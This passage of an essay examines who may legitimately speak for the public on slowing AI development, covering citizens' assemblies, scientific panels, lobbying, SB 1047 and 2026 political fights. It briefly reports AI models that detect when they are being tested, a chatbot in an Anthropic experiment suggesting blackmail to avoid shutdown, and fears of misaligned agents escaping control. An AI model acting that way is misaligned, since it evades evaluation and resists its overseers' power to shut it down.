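If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 – *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A trusted witness who raised the country's estimate from 50 to 90 per cent would change its decision without threatening anybody. This is why Landemore and Tang say that a stag hunt requires assurance rather than a world government.

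Assurance is harder to provide when there are more players. Suppose that the same numbers apply to a company with four rivals, and that one defector is enough to spoil the hunt. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, all four will do so only about 66 per cent of the time, which is slightly too low for the company to slow down.

The argument depends on the 3 in the table. If a country thinks that being the only one to race is worth 5, racing is better at every value of *p*, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A witness who proves that the rival has slowed down would then only confirm that the country can get the 5 by racing. President Trump seems to see the race this way. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang answer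 that a lead which might ruin everyone, including the country that holds it, is worth less than a shared slowdown. They are right if the danger is real, but political leaders also have to believe that it is, and better evidence about AI would probably do more to convince them than a citizens' assembly.

If they do believe it, they still need verification and a witness all sides trust. Outside evaluators such as METR could do some of the verifying. But the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which would give a rival company little reassurance and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Its members could not inspect a data centre, so they would need the evaluators to tell them what was happening. But they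 could judge whether the pace was acceptable with no money or national advantage at stake.

**Enforcement.** The assembly would have no power to stop anyone. Landemore's August essay proposes a global constitution for AI and compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces, though governments that violate it suffer some damage to their reputations. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable supplies of chips. That threat would work much better against countries that import their chips than against the United States, whose companies design the best ones. Weak enforcement matters less in a true stag hunt, where nobody wants to defect from a slowdown that everybody else is observing, but the slowdown would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by defecting whatever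 the others do.

**Selection.** An assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have roughly 180 members from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States, so neither of the two leading AI powers could control it. But the organisers would have to reach Chinese citizens at random and be sure that they could speak without fear. Washington would not trust the result if Beijing vetted the Chinese members, and Beijing would not trust it if the organisers recruited them without its knowledge. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a post by a supporter of assemblies, the European Union has shown through ten panels with about 2,000 randomly chosen citizens that people can deliberate across many languages. But those citizens all lived in democracies that share a body of law, so the precedent is little help with China.

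Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore would still prefer to hold in-person meetings in as many countries as possible before a global assembly, but fears that there may not be enough time. The August essay suggests three stages instead. First, AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do, producing a draft within months. Participants would then debate the draft online. National assemblies, referendums where possible and finally a global assembly could later amend or replace it.

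Landemore admits that the first stage would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. More than two billion people are not online. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some models gave more secular or more individualist answers than any country in the survey. If such models summarised the public's answers, they could tilt the result in the same direction. The larger difficulty for a decision about pace is that the companies whose speed is in question would own the models that asked the questions and summarised the answers.

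Even a draft within months might come too late. Amodei thought in September that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August post on the effective altruism movement's forum, suggests a more practical role. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and one could later review whether they acted legitimately.

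### Scientific panels that governments appoint

In 2023, Huw Price could find no body that assessed warnings about AI the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science, but governments have since created two.

The IPCC was founded in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected group of scientists selects from the nominees for expertise and regional balance. The authors assess published research and do none of their own for the panel. Their reports must be "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive". For example, the 2023 synthesis report says that in scenarios with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, global greenhouse gas emissions fall by about 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. It does not tell governments that they must accept that goal, or which of them should cut the most. An AI panel that followed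 the same rule could supply the figures that Ana and Ben both accept, but could not say which of them weighs the deaths correctly.

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, while their authors make sure the wording still fits the science. This makes the text harder for a government to dismiss, because its own delegates accepted it. But the procedure is slow, and it gives oil-exporting countries a chance to soften sentences they dislike. Governments can also leave, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel.

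The International AI Safety Report follows the rule against prescribing policy, but governments do not approve it line by line. Governments commissioned it at the British summit of November 2023, and Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate advisers who can comment on drafts but cannot veto the content. This makes the report quicker to produce and harder for a government to water down, but it also means that no government has endorsed every sentence.

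The second full edition appeared in February 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face and the autumn's argument about pacing. It describes models that can detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. It also says that several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It reports that experts disagree about whether people might lose control of AI, and it neither recommends nor opposes a pause.

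The United States supported the first edition but not the second. Critics of the safety movement can also object that the chair, Bengio, signed the pause letter and the call for a ban on superintelligence. A campaigner who edits the official summary of the evidence has some influence over what governments think is known. As safeguards, he shares the work with about 100 others, and readers can check the report's claims against the published research. A co-chair who doubts the danger would be a better safeguard, and would also make the report more useful to advocates because their opponents could not dismiss it so easily.

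The United Nations has a wider mandate. Its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report must also be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. The first is due at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

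These 40 people have a better claim to worldwide authorisation than any other group of AI experts. But many of the governments that voted for them are unelected, and those governments authorised the panel only to summarise the evidence, so a member who demanded a slowdown in its name would exceed its mandate. The General Assembly also confined the panel to non-military uses of AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the panel will help with pacing, because the United States and China are racing partly for military reasons.

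Under their own rules, neither AI panel can say whether the world should slow down, and no citizens' assembly has a mandate to do so. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, wants to place assemblies "at the heart of international AI governance". On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. The campaign could partner with the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which its supporters were setting up in 2025 with an initial focus on climate (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). If the UN adopted the idea, it could divide the work between its scientists and an assembly. Both would still report to governments, and the government with the most influence over frontier AI voted against creating the UN's scientific panel.

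## What happened when advocates made demands

Safety advocates have pressed their case without waiting for an assembly or a UN panel to take it up. For about a decade, most of them tried to persuade officials and company leaders in private. More recently, they have also run public campaigns, sponsored bills and put money into elections. Their opponents have done much the same and have had more money to spend on elections.

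### Persuasion behind closed doors

Many early advocates avoided publicity because they feared that if politicians and investors heard superintelligence was possible, somebody might race to build it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, grants that this fear was reasonable. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

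The private approach got results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to test models. Some of these gains proved fragile, since few voters knew about them or would defend them. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its law.

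Some of the persuasion took place inside government offices. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon warned that the network might crowd out other worries about AI and benefit the leading companies it had ties to. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert. Members of Congress could ignore the fellows' advice, and voters could remove the members, but voters cannot take an adviser's funding into account if they do not know who pays the adviser.

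Advocates who work this way reply that most policy work is private. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, reports that 70 per cent of the work of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, consists of work such as memos and letters to a single policymaker. Its guess is that perhaps 90 per cent of policy work inside administrations is equally hard to see. That may well be right, and officials probably speak more frankly in private. The drawback is that people who never see a memo cannot respond to it.

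People inside the movement have also had doubts. When a survey asked 17 prominent safety experts what mistakes the community was making, they mainly complained that it was too insular and argued too theoretically. Two of them are quoted in Transformer. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders could hardly tell how far to trust the movement's stated motives, because those motives tended to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking. Daniel Filan of METR asked what people would think if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies.

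### Asking for less than one wants

The angriest criticism from within the safety movement came in 2023 from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. They wrote that many advocates privately believed all work towards AI with general human abilities should stop. According to them, these advocates thought a stop was politically impossible, so in public they asked only for what seemed feasible and avoided sounding extreme. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false, and they think some advocates do it to gain influence.

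Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company keeps building stronger models but promises to add safeguards as the models reach certain levels of danger. Some advocates publicly praised these policies without saying that they wanted development to stop. As a result, Leahy and Alfour say, people repeatedly told them that they were a minority even among those worried about AI. Dario Amodei had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme position. Each advocate's silence therefore made it harder for others to call for a stop.

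A reader of the post objected that a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as he or she doesn't hide the preference for $20. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. But OliviaJ thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, and after moving to Washington had become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

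The wage example draws the line in about the right place. Concealment is worse when advocates claim to speak for the public, because people can't accept or reject an aim they have never heard. A voter who supports safety tests might not want to help a group whose real goal is to stop the technology, and is entitled to know if that is the goal. Concealment also gives opponents reason to suspect a hidden agenda. It is harder to say how common concealment was, since Leahy and Alfour rely on their own private conversations.

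### Going to the public

Some groups now pay to reach ordinary people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes several of them. One is ControlAI, a British non-profit led by Andrea Miotti. All the videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend 100,000 dollars a month. The Frame Fellowship trains experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60 per cent of their posts must be about AI's effects on society.

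Creators do not necessarily adopt their sponsors' views. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said after the paid episode that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Competition for viewers may distort the message more than sponsorship does. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The new title had some basis in a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, but he chose it because it was frightening. The video then got 10 million views, though that figure does not measure whether it persuaded anyone.

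Advocates have also looked for allies. Evangelical leaders signed the superintelligence statement, and unions and parents' groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode at 15, has worked with what Qureshi calls an "unlikely coalition" of grieving mothers, family-first conservatives, Hollywood actors and safety researchers.

Humans First shows how hard it can be to hold such an alliance together. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. It set out to be a nonpartisan grassroots movement, and recruited Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, to reach conservatives. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that she became its chair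 in April. Kremer later said that uniting left and right had been a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because the two sides operate so differently. Critics can fairly point out that this grassroots movement began with a billionaire's money and that its later supporters did not choose its founders, though this does not make those supporters insincere.

Advocates disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the movement's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears that a badly run popular campaign would damage both. Such a campaign might also abandon the issue of extinction for causes that draw bigger crowds, such as stopping data centres. Alex McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen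 to whichever organised groups turn up.

The risk of extinction has not drawn big crowds so far. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports an experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Of these harms, extinction made them least willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The largest protest that the campaign group PauseAI had ever held, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. This is a problem for McCoy's strategy, because a coalition about jobs, children and data centres would represent far more of the public, but its leaders could not honestly cite its size as support for a ban on superintelligence.

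Public campaigning also risks being associated with violence in a way that private memos do not. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Groups can answer for their own staff, even though they cannot control everyone who reads their forums. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

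### SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to passing an AI safety law, and both sides said the public supported them. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for safety, write safety protocols and be able to shut them down completely. It would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. The bill's three sponsors were two safety groups, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on the economy.

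The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) supplied the supporters with polls. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) told Californians that the bill might prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents thought it would hurt small and open-source developers most. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a different poll, in which 28 per cent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. Just before answering, those voters had read that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state.

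The two polls came from the same state in the same summer, so the questions must account for much of the difference in results. After critics complained about its earlier polling, AIPI wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters supported the bill. This is the best of the evidence because an opponent had agreed to the wording.

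Supporters then claimed more than the polls had shown. When Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* cited the 65 per cent who backed it as written. But voters who had just read a short description of the bill had not compared it with the version Anthropic wanted. In September, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action cited a newer poll of 1,136 voters as showing that "the vast majority of the public doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves". That is very likely true, but a person can distrust the companies and still dislike this particular law.

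Opponents claimed to defend the public's prosperity. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber told Governor Gavin Newsom that the rules in SB 1047 were premature and would stifle American advances. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, quotes its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* as saying that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies" while neglecting real harms.

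The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Hill quotes his argument that a law limited to the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not dismiss the danger, but wrote that the bill was not the best way of "protecting the public from real threats", as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reports. So the governor was also speaking for the public, and he and the legislators had been elected, unlike the sponsors, lobbyists and pollsters.

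The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to the veto as people who make demands in a democracy should. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they expressed disappointment and promised to keep working on legislation. They also called the veto a setback for the whole world, since 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list were in California. If they were right, one state's governor would have been deciding for billions of people who could not vote for him whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

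### Seven days in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which models learn from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

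Coxon had less to gain from speaking out than most employees. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares would have vested. He knew at first hand how quickly models were improving. He also spoke for others, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply does not show how many other staff agree.

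Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which combines Agence France-Presse and Reuters reports, confirms that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Altman added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and wanted the government's help with international coordination.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Reporters at his golf course in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He answered that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that he wanted to stay ahead of China.

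On Monday 14 September Trump went much further. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, in posts quoted in the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". During a live interview, he also telephoned Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. The two men agreed that people were being far too alarmist.

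Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They may sincerely fear the technology, or they may be seeking regulatory capture, and his posts do not help establish which. Winning an election gave him the right to refuse Amodei's request, but it did not give him special knowledge of whether a swarm of AI agents could escape control. He claimed that his own intelligence was the only safeguard required, which is quite close to the guardianship that critics accuse advocates of wanting, although his authority is limited to a term that ends in January 2029.

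In *Dario Is Right*, written on 17 September, Grech (2026) complains that Altman and Musk went silent as soon as Trump attacked the position they had just endorsed. They had lost nothing by agreeing, whereas Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, which had tried to label it a security risk. Grech concludes that the public has "no actual proxy in the room". The criticism was somewhat unfair to Altman, whose company signed agreements with outside evaluators two months later. Voters also elect members of Congress to be their proxies, though Congress had not yet agreed on a law.

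### Was the backlash organised?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had already blamed the public's alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological manipulation campaign, tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

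The critics were right that advocates pay video creators, that foundations paid for advisers in Congress, and that the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Not all the critics allege a conspiracy. In July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor reported. That is a serious concern about any plan that leaves a handful of approved companies in charge. But nobody has produced evidence that the September alarm was staged, and Coxon, who gave up his shares in Anthropic, would be an unlikely participant in a plot to enrich it.

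Tyler Johnston turned the accusation round. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Four of them were:

- calling effective altruism a "doomer cult"
- linking AI safety to the "woke left"
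- criticising METR
- arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary

All nine were long-standing, and all jumped immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry funds. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

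The analysis is good evidence about who was posting, but weaker evidence of coordination. A plan would produce a sudden jump in nine arguments at once, but so would many people reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the year. Johnston searched only for posts that attacked advocates, so he could not compare them with posts on the other side, which must also have jumped that week. He reports that some heavy posters had no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who think the safety warnings are hype. To show coordination, he would need evidence such as shared scripts or payments.

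Like ControlAI, a campaign for the opposite cause has offered to pay creators. Obsolete, a publication about AI, describes how marketing agencies offered them deals such as 5,000 dollars for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. The agencies' client was Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the industry's largest political fund.

Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he is the executive director of the Midas Project, which campaigns against secrecy at AI companies. A Future of Life Institute podcast covers his group's investigation of OpenAI and the subpoena that OpenAI sent it. In his article, Johnston asks readers to consider who funds the critics of AI safety, and the same question applies to the Midas Project. He concedes that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Readers can check the posts he collected for themselves, but they have to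 rely more on his judgement about which accounts to include and what counts as a tie to the industry.

### Money in elections

The industry's main political fund is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *The Influence Machine* puts its total at more than 140 million dollars given or promised. Transformer reported in the spring of 2026 that the network had officially disclosed a little over 75 million.

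On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safety laws. The industry's total is seven times that gift, but Public First has other donors, so the gap between the two sides is smaller. Sacks has since started his own super PAC, which would widen the gap.

Both sides also have resources beyond election money. The movement's donors pay for research, training and policy groups, so Sacks is right that it is well funded. The companies have lobbyists, advertising budgets and products that more than a billion people use. Counting only super PAC money therefore understates the movement's resources, and counting only charitable grants leaves out the industry's.

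Leading the Future, on the industry's side, discloses all its donors, while some money on the safety side passes through non-profits that don't have to name theirs. Such secrecy is harder to excuse in a movement whose members ask AI companies to allow inspections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the safety side for this, but adds that Build American AI, on the industry's side, almost certainly has secret donors too.

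Some people who work on AI's present harms think money from both sides is making things worse. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money has polarised the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as a cause to join or fight, just when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### Two draft laws

In 2026, advocates who agreed about the danger disagreed about legislation. Much of the dispute was over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. AI companies have long wanted it because it would give them one set of rules to follow. Safety groups have won some of their best results in the states, and many do not want to lose them.

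In *The flood*, Leicht describes a federal draft from the summer under which Congress would strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Leicht thought the gains for safety were real, even if a better deal might come along. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright and called the clause overriding state laws a sign of industry capture. One of these groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has ties to Public First, the network that Anthropic had funded, so donations from AI companies do not always buy agreement with the industry.

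The second dispute was about a bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

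Under the court test in Anthropic's draft, officials would have to convince a judge that disaster was imminent. Suppose they think that a new model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within two years. They would probably lose in court, but if the law required a licence, they could refuse one until the company had lowered that figure. In June, Amodei had asked for a government able to block or reverse a release. His company's draft would have made that power hard to use in the uncertain cases where people want it.

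The court test has some merit. A government that can block any model on suspicion could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic gives the company reason to worry about this. Whether the worry justifies such a strict test depends on how judges behave, how often officials abuse their powers and how likely Congress is to pass something better. "Safety requires it" is therefore a weak argument for either draft, even from people who have studied AI safety for years.

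While the bill was confidential, Anthropic could discuss it with congressional staff, but voters could not discuss it at all. The company promised to correct the wording only after a newspaper printed it.

### Influence without permission

Coxon's resignation led, within a week, to a public answer from the president of the United States. That was a great deal of influence for an unelected 27-year-old, but it doesn't show that Coxon spoke for the public, because people can gain influence without the public's permission. Coxon had a frightening message and a platform that spread it, Brockman and Andreessen have money, and the fellows in Congress worked near the people who write laws.

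Some campaigns succeed even though most people dislike them. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes, and the public strongly objected to its methods. But according to research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer cites, the protests greatly raised the profile of the issue, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. The protesters seem to have had influence without the public's authorisation.

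Failure is also poor evidence that advocates lacked public support or the right to speak. Most Californians with an opinion on SB 1047 probably supported it, but it did not become law. The British campaign against the slave trade started in 1787 and took 20 years to win a ban. Former slaves were among the campaigners, and they had just as much right to speak about slavery during the years when Parliament ignored them.

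A claim to speak for people has to rest on something that was true before anyone knew whether the demand would succeed. The Pennsylvania petitioners had a good claim because they lived near the proposed data centre, spoke for themselves, and asked for a decision about their own town. Their claim would have been just as good if the developers had built the data centre anyway. Advocates who want to slow AI down for everyone cannot collect signatures from everyone a slowdown would affect, and neither can the companies that want to carry on.
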